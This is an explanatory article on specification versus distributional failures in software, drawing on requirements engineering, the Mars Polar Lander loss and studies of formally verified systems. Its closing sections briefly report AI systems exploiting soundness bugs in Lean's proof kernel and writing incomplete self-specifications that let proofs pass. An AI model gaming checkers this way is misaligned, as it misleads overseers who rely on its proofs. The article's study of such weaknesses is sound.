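# Specification failures and distributional failures in software, and how engineers guard against each

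## What separates a specification failure from a distributional failure

A specification failure is caused by an error or omission in the specification. A distributional failure occurs when software encounters inputs or conditions that its designers did not anticipate or test. For example, a payroll program built on a misread tax rule has a specification failure and will underpay people from its first month. If the program instead runs correctly for years and then breaks in a year with 53 weekly paydays, which nobody had thought about, the failure is distributional.

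The difference matters because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Rereading the specification does little to protect against an input nobody has imagined. If the tests check for the wrong result, running more of them won't help much either. AI-safety researchers apply the same distinction to trained systems. Many real failures have both causes.

### Faults and failures

In everyday speech, "bug", "error" and "failure" mean much the same. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the cause of the error, and it can lie dormant until some input activates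 it. In *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults*, Bergstra (2012) starts the chain with human mistakes, which cause faults. Faults cause errors, and some errors qualify as failures. Bergstra also complains that writers on software testing hardly ever define "fault", though they use the word constantly.

Code is faulty only relative to what it should have done, which could mean what people need or what a document specifies. Avizienis and colleagues measure failure against what people need. On their definition, a service can fail by violating its specification, but it can also fail while meeting the specification in every detail, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

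### Requirements, specifications and the world between them

In the 1990s, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a specification relates to the need it is meant to meet. Zave says they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better. Their framework matured into the 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering".

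Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, is a condition that people want to be true in the world around the machine. An environment assumption, E, is something the designers take to be true of that world whatever the software does. A specification, S, describes what the software must do, and it mentions only events and states that the software shares with its surroundings, such as the signals it receives and sends. The three fit together when

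$$E, S \vdash R$$

The symbol ⊢ stands for entailment, which means that R must follow from E and S without any further knowledge of the world.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot detect entries directly, but it receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Each entry requires its own push, and nobody can push a locked barrier, so the specification does not need to mention entries. The software must count coins and pushes, and whenever the counts are equal, it must lock the barrier before the next visitor can push it. If the software does this and both facts about the turnstile hold, entries cannot exceed payments.

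The argument can fail in four places. First, the requirement itself may be wrong. The zoo in the example does not want payments and entries to alternate, because that would inconvenience teachers in charge of groups of children. A developer who missed this might require each visitor to enter before the next coin is accepted. The developer could then derive a correct specification from that requirement and implement it correctly, but the system would still delay school groups. Second, the requirement may be right but the specification too weak to secure it. For example, if the specification requires the program to apply the lock but sets no time limit, a program could comply and still be too slow to stop the next visitor from entering without paying.

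The assumptions may also be false, as when two small children squeeze through on a single push. Or the code may depart from a correct specification, which is an implementation error. For example, if a programmer locks the barrier once pushes exceed coins, instead of once they equal them, one visitor too many gets in.

In verification, engineers compare the software with its specification, which can reveal the programmer's mistake but not the other three problems. In validation, they compare the specification with what people need, and this is where they would have to find the problems with the alternating-coin rule, the missing time limit and the squeezing children. Most testing is verification because, as Avizienis and colleagues observe, testers looking for development faults generally judge the output by the specification. A tester working from the alternation rule would record a pass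 when the turnstile rejected the teacher's second coin.

False assumptions are especially hard to catch from inside a software team. Jackson describes the specification as a bridge that lets programmers reason about the software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement. This is convenient, but a programmer who sees only S has no way to notice that E is false. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) takes an example from the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde. A train's software must keep the doors closed whenever its speed input is not zero, while passengers need them closed whenever the train is moving. These conditions are equivalent only while the speed sensor and the door mechanism work as the designers assumed. If the sensor reads zero on a moving train, software that meets its specification may open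 the doors.

*Reliability requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, describes a similar case in Warsaw in September 1993. A plane landed in a thunderstorm, and for nine seconds its computer-controlled brakes did not work because the braking system still treated the plane as airborne. The plane ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. The inquiry found that the braking software had operated according to its specification. The link between the world and the software's inputs had failed, so the system did not register that the plane was on the ground.

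An assumption can also start out true and become false, as a statement about traffic or users' habits might within a few years. Jackson points out that E has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running, and that a new system almost always changes its surroundings, sometimes in ways that are very hard to predict.

### How often a fault matters

Zave and Jackson's relation either holds or does not. It gives no idea of how often a broken link will hurt anyone. For that, reliability engineers use the operational profile, the set of inputs a system meets in use together with how often each occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the textbook formula for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. In simplified notation, the probability of failure on the next input is

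$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,F(x)$$

Here P(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every possible input. Zhao states the formula for dangerous failures of a safety system, but it works for any clearly defined failure.

Suppose a program has one fault, which only one input triggers. In testing, that input appears once in a million, so the program fails once per million inputs, and 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it. The owners then put the program to a new use, in which the same input appears once in a hundred, so the program fails 10,000 times per million inputs. The code is the same and still fails only on that input, but the input is now more frequent. Engineers call such a difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use a distribution shift.

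Faults that very rarely cause failures are common. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, about once every 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Leaving the 5,000-year faults alone therefore makes sense as long as people keep using the product the same way. The 5,000-year figure depends on both the fault and the pattern of use, and a new pattern of use can shorten it drastically.

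The same arithmetic applies to programs that learn from examples. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply it to trained classifiers and remark that the usual accuracy score assumes the test set has the same mix of inputs as real use. Developers' existing data often has a different mix, because they tend to collect similar numbers of examples from each category, even when some categories are rare in real use.

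A wrong requirement adds to the sum without any shift in the inputs, because F(x) is 1 on inputs that are common from the start. School parties, for example, visit zoos every week of the summer term. But someone has to decide what counts as a failure, and if that person goes by the specification, F(x) is 0 for the teacher with a handful of coins. The calculated failure probability can then be zero while a class of children waits at the gate. The formula therefore works well for distributional failures but poorly for specification failures, unless whoever scores the results knows what the users need.

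### Human error and the standard terms

An implementation error is not strictly a flaw in the specification, but the classic distinction groups it with specification failures because in both cases a person wrote down the wrong thing, in English or in code, and an ordinary input can expose the mistake. Careful reading could be enough to find it, without imagining new circumstances. Avizienis and colleagues also classify both specification mistakes and coding mistakes as human-made faults that enter during development.

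This grouping obscures the difference between faulty specifications and faulty code. Jackson uses the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as an example of relatively straightforward programming errors, which he contrasts with failures in which the software may satisfy its specification and the results are still disastrous. In a later essay, *Engineering and Software Engineering*, he sees good reason to think that most of the failures that have caused deaths and financial losses do not come from programs departing from a formal specification. If he is right, a team that puts all its effort into verification is working on the smaller part of the problem. It is therefore worth recording, for any failure in this group, whether the specification or the code was at fault.

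The taxonomy of Avizienis and colleagues, a natural reference for standard terminology, includes "specification fault" but not "distributional fault". It sorts faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the fault arose in development or in use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether the person who introduced it meant harm. Eight two-way choices would allow 256 combinations, of which Avizienis and colleagues consider 31 likely. The term "specification fault" covers omissions, misinterpretations and unwarranted assumptions. The closest concepts to a distributional fault are the activation pattern, which is the input that triggers a dormant fault, and coverage, which is how well the situations in which engineers analyse a system represent those it will meet in operation. In these terms, a distributional failure is roughly a dormant development fault whose activation pattern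 fell outside the coverage of the tests.

*The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of course slides from the University of Waterloo, comes closer to the distinction between specification and distributional failures. According to the slides, wrong behaviour happens either because the requirements call for it, because someone misunderstood the situation, or because the requirements never mention the situation and something unplanned occurs. Both are defects in the requirements, so this account leaves out cases where a rule is correct and general but the code breaks it only on an input nobody tried.

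*The landscape of software failure cause models*, by Feinbube, Tröger and Polze, surveys 156 papers on why software fails and checks them for five established vocabularies, including the IEEE glossary and that of Avizienis and colleagues. The vocabularies conflict even on basic terms: an "error" in the IEEE glossary is a "fault" in Avizienis's. The distinction between specification and distributional failures does not come from any of the five, so it seems best to treat it as a working distinction rather than a standardised one. The survey also found that many of the papers dealt only with defects in source code and that models of the conditions that activate a fault were rare, which suggests that distributional failures have been studied less.

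### Two questions to ask of any failure

Engineers can classify a failure by asking whether the designers had anticipated the failing input and whether the specification was right about it. A specification that lacks a necessary rule counts as wrong. The answers combine in four ways, and the turnstile can illustrate each.

| | Specification right about the input | Specification wrong or silent |
|---|---|---|
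| **Input anticipated** | Implementation error: the programmer's slip lets in one visitor too many | Specification failure: the rule rejects a teacher's second coin |
| **Input not anticipated** | Distributional failure: the coin counter overflows on a record day | Both at once: two children enter on one push |

The specification for the overflowing counter correctly requires a true count of coins. The programmer reserved enough memory to count to 65,535, and nobody expected a zoo to take more coins than that before a restart. The failure counts as distributional because the coding fault is harmless under every pattern of use that anyone had considered.

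It is harder to judge whether an input was anticipated, because nearly any input looks foreseeable after an accident. A test, a clause in the specification or an entry in a hazard analysis is better evidence than anyone's memory. Judging the specification is also difficult. Avizienis and colleagues concede that people may recognise a specification fault only after it has caused damage, and that they can disagree about whether a failure occurred at all.

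Even a well-documented failure can fit more than one category. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator was tracking whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson treats this as a correct requirement that someone implemented wrongly. An engineer could equally well call it a false assumption about the environment, that the valve always follows the current. On that reading, a stuck valve was the input nobody had anticipated.

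## Mars Polar Lander and the requirement that was never written

NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed on 3 December 1999 because its software treated a brief signal from an unfolding leg as proof that the craft was on the ground. Like the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, the lander's touchdown sensors could give a reading that did not match what had physically happened. Leg tests had shown the false signals more than two years before the landing attempt, but the software requirements did not call for discarding them. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the main contractor.

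### The last minutes of the descent

JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes the sequence of events that a review board considered most probable. The lander's three legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while it still hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, but the jolt of unfolding could also trigger it for a few hundredths of a second. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If two readings in a row were positive, it recorded a touchdown and kept that record after the signal ended.

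About a minute later, the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, and the software could now act on a recorded touchdown. It had already recorded one, so it shut down the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and it fell the rest of the way, hitting the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of landing, or their thrust could tip the lander over, so the designers let the first leg to touch down trigger the shutdown. As a result, a false signal from a single leg was enough to shut off the engines.

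No telemetry confirms any of this, because the lander had no way of transmitting during its descent. It lost contact with Earth as planned when it turned to enter the atmosphere. To save money, the project's managers had decided to pay only for things that directly helped it land safely. The board found this decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the wider Mars programme, which needed to learn from a loss.

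The evidence comes from ground tests after the loss, in which engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, intended for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. JPL reports that the false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one run and 16, 12 and 25 in the other. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two positive readings in a row, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths, the result depends on timing, and a 12-millisecond signal has about a one-in-five chance of producing two. Each run included a signal longer than 20 milliseconds, so either run's signals would have stopped the engines early.

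The board had "little doubt" about the cause, though it could not rule out others, such as a loss of control. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), by a separate team, describes an early shutdown as almost certain if the lander began descending on its engines.

### One missing line of code

In simplified form, the software ran this logic for each leg:

```
every 10 milliseconds:
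    previous = current
    current = read_sensor()
    if previous and current:
        touchdown = true
    if touchdown and sensor_ok and reached_40_m:
        stop_engines()

once, on reaching 40 metres:
    if previous and current:
        sensor_ok = false
    reached_40_m = true
```

After the descent begins, nothing sets `touchdown` back to false. The check at 40 metres excludes a sensor as faulty only if it is still giving positive readings. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check and `touchdown` remained true.

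For the 2001 lander, engineers added one line:

```
every 10 milliseconds:
    previous = current
    current = read_sensor()
    touchdown = false        # added
    if previous and current:
        touchdown = true
    if touchdown and sensor_ok and reached_40_m:
        stop_engines()
```

Now only the two latest readings count, so a signal from the unfolding legs has no effect once it ends. A real landing still produces two positive readings within about 20 milliseconds, well inside the 50-millisecond limit.

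### How the requirement went missing

In September 1996, engineers revised the requirements for the lander as a whole. The software team worked from a more detailed document, the software requirements specification, which was supposed to include every lander requirement that concerned the software but omitted one clause.

| System requirement | Software requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry into the atmosphere | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
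| Do not use the readings until 12 metres above the surface (later 40 metres) | None |
| Test each sensor before use and ignore any that has failed | Mark a sensor as bad if it gives two positive readings when touchdown detection is switched on |
| Accept a touchdown after two positive readings in a row from one sensor | The same, for any sensor not marked as bad |

The software started reading the sensors early to keep the processor load constant, because sudden changes in load had caused problems on other missions. As a result, it was already reading them when the legs unfolded. The altitude clause was meant to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals, but it stated only the altitude and not the reason for it.

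The board's report is inconsistent about who knew of the false signals. In one place it describes the behaviour as understood, and in another it states that the software designers and systems engineers were unaware of it. The dates suggest that only the people who worked on the legs knew. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. At a meeting two weeks later, the software team went through the touchdown code line by line without considering them. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend.

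A test of the spacecraft on 4 June 1998 could still have exposed the problem. Technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were miswired because of a mistake in a drawing, so their signals did not register. They discovered this when they pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing and got no signal. They corrected the wiring, pushed again and got the expected signal. They did not unfold the legs again, so nobody saw how the software handled the false signals.

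Another test gave the engineers misplaced confidence. They simulated a sensor stuck in the "on" position, which the software correctly ignored, but they never simulated a signal that came and went.

Engineers eventually found the fault by accident during a test on the 2001 lander. One of them pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and let go, but the software later shut down the engines anyway.

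### Defences against a missing requirement

Testing the software against its specification would not have helped much. The specification required a landing signal after two positive readings from a good sensor, but it set no limit on how old the readings could be. The code met that requirement, and even proving this mathematically would have left the fault in place.

Requirements tracing is a more direct defence. Engineers link each system requirement to the software requirements that implement it, and then to the tests that check them. Any requirement without a link needs an explanation. On the lander, this would have exposed the missing altitude clause, but only if the engineers had traced each clause separately. The clause was part of a longer numbered requirement, and the rest of it had a counterpart in the software document.

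Tracing also cannot recover knowledge that nobody wrote down. Programmers who had read the altitude clause could still have argued that their code complied, because it did not act on the readings until 40 metres. A clause about false signals from the unfolding legs would have been much harder to misread. The board therefore recommended that engineers document how every hardware input to a software decision behaves, and that testers include brief and spurious signals in their tests.

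Independent review can supply some of this missing knowledge if the right people take part and check the evidence themselves. On this project, the flight system manager chaired all the subsystem reviews, and managers usually accepted Lockheed Martin's answers to reviewers' concerns without independent technical support. Much of the development team worked 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. The independent team estimated that the lander and its companion orbiter were together underfunded by at least 30%.

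JPL carried out a further review after losing the orbiter in September 1999. More than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted outcome and works back through its possible causes. They listed a premature touchdown signal as one possibility, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns. Simulating a brief touchdown signal at 1,500 metres would have been a better check than relying on that description.

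The safety researcher Nancy Leveson of MIT later developed a broader method that also starts from the unwanted outcome, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It came too late for this mission, but its four steps show how analysts could have arrived at the missing requirement:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is a destroyed lander, and one hazard is that the engines stop while it is still well above the ground.
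2. Draw the control structure, including the commands and the feedback. The software commands the engines, and it receives feedback from the radar and the leg sensors.
3. Find the commands that could be unsafe. A shutdown command in mid-air causes a crash, while a late or missing command after landing can tip the lander over.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about. The software might stop the engines in mid-air if a sensor gave a positive reading without touching the ground, or if an old reading remained in memory.

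At the fourth step, analysts would need to ask the leg engineers when a sensor might give a false reading, which the June 1997 test had shown. They could then write a requirement that no signal from before the 40-metre point may contribute to an engine shutdown, along with a test that injects such a signal. STPA prompts analysts to ask the question, but they still have to check the answer against the real hardware and code, as the fault tree showed.

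### JPL's design rules in 2025

Revision 11 of JPL's *Design Principles*, effective from 16 October 2025, addresses several of the lander's weaknesses (JPL, 2025). The rule closest to the missing line of code concerns fault protection, the part of a spacecraft that detects malfunctions and responds to them. Fault-protection monitors must reflect the spacecraft's current condition, and designers must make sure the monitors clear stale data, but the rule does not obviously cover landing logic.

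Another rule requires filtering in the receiving circuit wherever a spurious signal could set off a catastrophic response. A filter alone would have been awkward for the lander because the false signals in some leg tests averaged 33 milliseconds, and waiting that long would have used up most of the 50 milliseconds available for stopping the engines.

Testers must now move deployable parts through their full range, unless this would put the hardware at significant risk. They must also use the final flight configuration to check functions that depend on electrical or mechanical polarity, which might catch some wiring mistakes. Live telemetry during critical events is mandatory for JPL's main class of missions. It is only recommended for NASA's most risk-tolerant class and for non-NASA missions. Projects can apply for a waiver from any mandatory rule.

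The section on entry, descent and landing contains only a note that no design principles now exist for that scenario. A team building a lander would therefore have to recognise that the general rules on stale data and spurious signals apply to its touchdown software.

JPL does not intend fault protection to remedy design errors. NASA guidance on safety-critical software is stricter for crewed spacecraft, requiring the system to limit the harm from hazardous software behaviour during flight. On Mars Polar Lander, such a safeguard could have rejected a touchdown record that took effect as the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres.

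### How often requirements are to blame

The best-known evidence comes from Lutz (1993), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, which examined software errors found during integration and system testing of two earlier JPL spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The most common sources were gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. The lander's fault fits both descriptions. But Lutz studied only two spacecraft from one laboratory, and testers caught these errors before launch, so the results do not show what share of mission losses requirements errors cause.

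Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers on complicated systems keep discovering requirements after deployment, however good the initial process. Their small study of seven spacecraft, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examined requirements that changed because of problems after launch. Engineers rarely corrected a wrong requirement and more often added a new one to handle a rare event or to compensate for failing or limited hardware. Some missing requirements are therefore very hard to find in advance, unlike the lander's, which someone could have written from existing test results.

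Prokop (2024), NASA's technical fellow for software, lists 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. The incident table has a column for missing code, which fits the lander's absent reset. However, Prokop classifies incidents by how the software first misbehaved in operation and notes that the root causes may not all lie in software. Code can be missing because a requirement was never written, or because a programmer overlooked an existing one. The list also covers only serious failures and close calls, so it cannot be used to estimate how often requirements errors occur in software generally.

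Counts based on news reports are even weaker evidence. In December 1999, journalists could report that the lander had gone silent, but not that a clause was missing from a software document. The omission came to light only after investigators examined internal records and repeated the leg tests, and many organisations never publish such an inquiry. News coverage also favours dramatic failures and leaves out most errors that testers catch, including the kind Lutz counted. A dataset built from news reports may therefore show few requirements failures only because reporters had no access to the requirements.

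### Was the input anticipated, and was the specification right?

Judging by the written evidence, the lander's designers had anticipated the false signals. The 1997 leg test recorded them, and the altitude clause was partly meant to guard against them. The software specification omitted them, so the loss was a specification failure, assuming the board identified the right cause. The failure stemmed from a false assumption about the environment, that two consecutive positive readings from a working sensor meant a leg was on the ground. Judged only by what the software designers knew, the input was also unanticipated, and the loss would count as both a specification failure and a distributional failure.

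## Formally verified software and what a proof leaves unchecked

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks the proof. Such a proof can rule out coding mistakes on more inputs than anyone could test, but it would not have saved Mars Polar Lander. Researchers have examined several verified programs and shown where the remaining faults lie.

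### Preconditions and postconditions

A formal specification usually has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition defines what must be true of the output for each of them. For a program p, the proof establishes

$$\forall x:\ \text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Post}(x, p(x))$$

In words, whenever an input x meets the precondition, the output p(x) meets the postcondition.

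Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use sorting to show how such a specification can go wrong. Suppose the postcondition requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must therefore also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even "the same items" needs care. If it means only that the same values appear, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A complete specification counts them:

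```
sort(a) returns b
    requires  nothing (any finite list of whole numbers will do)
    ensures   b[i] <= b[j] whenever i < j
    ensures   each number occurs as often in b as in a
```

For any given input, exactly one list meets both postconditions, so a program proven to meet them sorts correctly. There are about 10^96 different lists of ten 32-bit numbers, too many to test, but the proof covers all of them and longer lists too.

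Formal verification can cover every input because it analyzes the code without running it on particular values. For example, a sorting program might repeatedly find the smallest remaining item and swap it into the next place. The programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here, the invariant is that after k passes, the k smallest items are at the front in order, and the list still has all its original items. It holds before the first pass, and each pass preserves it. After the last pass, it implies both postconditions, that the list is sorted and that it has all its original items. In languages such as Dafny, an automatic solver does most of this reasoning. In Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

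Unlike sorting, binary search needs a precondition. It finds a number by repeatedly halving a list, which works only if the list is already sorted. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) shows four ways to get the specification wrong for a program that must return the first position of a number, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Mistake in the specification | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|
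| The precondition forbids repeated numbers | The proof succeeds but does not cover valid lists such as 10, 20, 20 |
| The precondition allows unsorted lists | A correct binary search fails verification |
| The postcondition never allows −1 | A correct program fails verification |
| The postcondition allows any position of the number | The proof succeeds even for a program that returns the last position |

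A failed proof at least prompts the programmer to look again. The first and last mistakes are more dangerous because they make the proof easier. For example, if no input can meet the precondition, every program passes verification.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program correctly, and the developers had formally verified their implementations.

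The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, looked for assumptions, and wrote tests to break them. They also used fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with many random or mutated inputs. Their fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and simulated operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs in total.

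| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code around the proved part | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one |

The unverified code passed messages and files between the proved part and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs could make servers crash or hang. Chapar's algorithms, for example, required a reliable network, but its servers communicated over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Another bug involved code that the tools had generated from a verified Verdi function, whose proof did not cover memory use. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, this code ran out of stack memory on the leading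 server and crashed it.

The researchers demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines to disable the code that discarded duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider discarding duplicates part of the property they meant to prove. The original program did discard them, so the gap had not caused a failure, but a later programmer could have introduced one and the program would still have passed verification.

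Engineers can check a specification for gaps by deliberately breaking the program and running the verifier again. If the changed version passes, either the change was harmless or the specification is missing something. For example, if a sorting program is replaced with one that always returns an empty list and the verifier still accepts it, the specification has failed to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

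Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found no bugs in the protocols themselves, which the proofs covered. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more features and far more users to report problems. The three verified prototypes are also a small sample.

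### Random programs and a verified compiler

An earlier study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, found a similar pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

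Comparing compilers in this way works only if each test program has one correct result. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and a program that depends on any of them can give different results under different correct compilers. Csmith had to generate varied programs that avoided this dependence. Over three years, the researchers tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

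CompCert was one of the 11 compilers tested, and its developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith exposed six bugs in CompCert's front end, the unverified part that first processes the source code. One bug made CompCert produce code that evaluated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although the expression is always true because the right-hand side is either 0 or 1.

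Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the size limit on a number in one instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor could not represent. The assembler, which runs next, rejected such numbers, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

Csmith found many bugs in the other compilers' middle stages, which rearrange programs to make them faster, but none in CompCert's. Partly in response to the front-end bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, Csmith could find no mistranslations in the development version. This is strong evidence that CompCert correctly translates the kinds of program Csmith could generate, but at the time those did not include programs with floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion,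 among other things.

### What a proof changes

A valid proof rules out implementation errors for every input that meets the precondition, including inputs nobody has imagined. If failure means violating the postcondition, F(x) in the failure formula from the first section is 0 for all those inputs. A distribution shift among them therefore cannot cause such a failure, so a proof protects against many distributional failures as well as ordinary coding mistakes.

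A programmer who tried to prove that the zoo turnstile's coin counter always equals the number of coins inserted would fail, because the counter cannot go past 65,535. The programmer could enlarge the counter or add a precondition that limits the number of coins between restarts. The precondition would make a hidden assumption explicit, so the zoo could check it against its visitor numbers. Engineers who reused the code elsewhere would have to check the assumption again, a step that was critical for the Ariane 5 rocket.

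After a proof, the remaining risk is that the specification, the assumptions about the environment or the verification tools are wrong. In unverified code, a coding mistake alone can violate a required property. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can violate a proved property only if a mistake in the specification or verifier also hides the coding mistake.

Formally verified software is also practical. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean language, describes SampCert, which generates the random noise used to protect individuals' privacy in published statistics. Subtle errors in such noise have broken the privacy guarantees of real systems, and testing a few outputs would be unlikely to reveal them. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof and runs in Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms service. For one common type of noise, it is more than twice as fast as the ordinary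 library diffprivlib.

The main objection to formal verification has long been the amount of work it takes. In one set of short competition programs, the longest program has 334 lines and the longest proof has 1,769. AI systems can now do much of this work.

### AI systems that write proofs

Between February and April 2026, the Lean developer Kim Morrison used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to build lean-zip, a file-compression library with proofs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the work took about 660 agent sessions. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte returns the original.

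This theorem has the same kind of gap as the first sorting specification, because it would also hold for two functions that left the data untouched. Other theorems or tests must establish that lean-zip makes files smaller and that other programs can read the compressed files.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post, describes an attempt to break the library. Its author removed the proofs and documentation, then set a Claude agent to work on the code. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and every proof assumes is correct. It also found that a 156-byte ZIP file whose listed size was several exabytes could crash the program. The crash occurred in the part that reads ZIP headers, for which nobody had written any theorems.

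Flaws in the proof checkers themselves are also becoming a greater concern. The tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all outside the part that reasons about proofs. In July 2026, however, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a second, independently written checker accepted it too. Lean's developers had a fix within days. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expected more such cases, saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

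Another bug let a few lines "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, because a text-handling function behaved differently in Lean's logic and in its compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) notes that this trick depended on trusting the compiler. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and the list for this one included that trust. Anyone who accepts a proof from a stranger should therefore read the list and recheck the proof with an up-to-date kernel.

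### Whether the specification matches the request

When an AI system writes the specification, the code and the proof, it can leave the same requirement out of all three. *SWE-Proof*, by Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), is the most informative study of this problem so far because it uses real software. They built a formal specification, a corrected implementation and a proof for each of 500 reported problems from existing Python projects.

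One report concerned a plotting library that cut off parts of histograms. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plotted area and each edge of the area to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program could meet the specification by drawing an enormous area with a tiny histogram in the middle.

To check their specifications, the researchers confirmed that the original faulty code failed verification and that the corrected code usually failed too when they deliberately made small changes to it. AI auditors then tried to write wrong programs that would pass. The researchers acknowledge that these checks can't guarantee that the specifications match what people wanted, because the original reports were in ordinary language.

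They then tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8:

- About a quarter of its fixes that passed every hidden test still gave a wrong result on some input.
- Without a formal specification, it resolved 85.0% of the problems. With a correct one, it resolved 95.1%.
- When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of these specifications passed an audit.

The defective specifications usually constrained only part of the required behaviour, as in the sorting example. The ten-point gain comes partly from the specification itself, because a correct one gives the model a more precise description of what people want. The model could make good use of a correct specification, so writing one was the harder part.

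*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on 400 smaller problems in four programming languages. Without repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 produced 338 programs that passed verification against specifications it had written itself. For 99 of them, about three in ten, the specification was incomplete, so the proof was valid but left part of the requirement unchecked.

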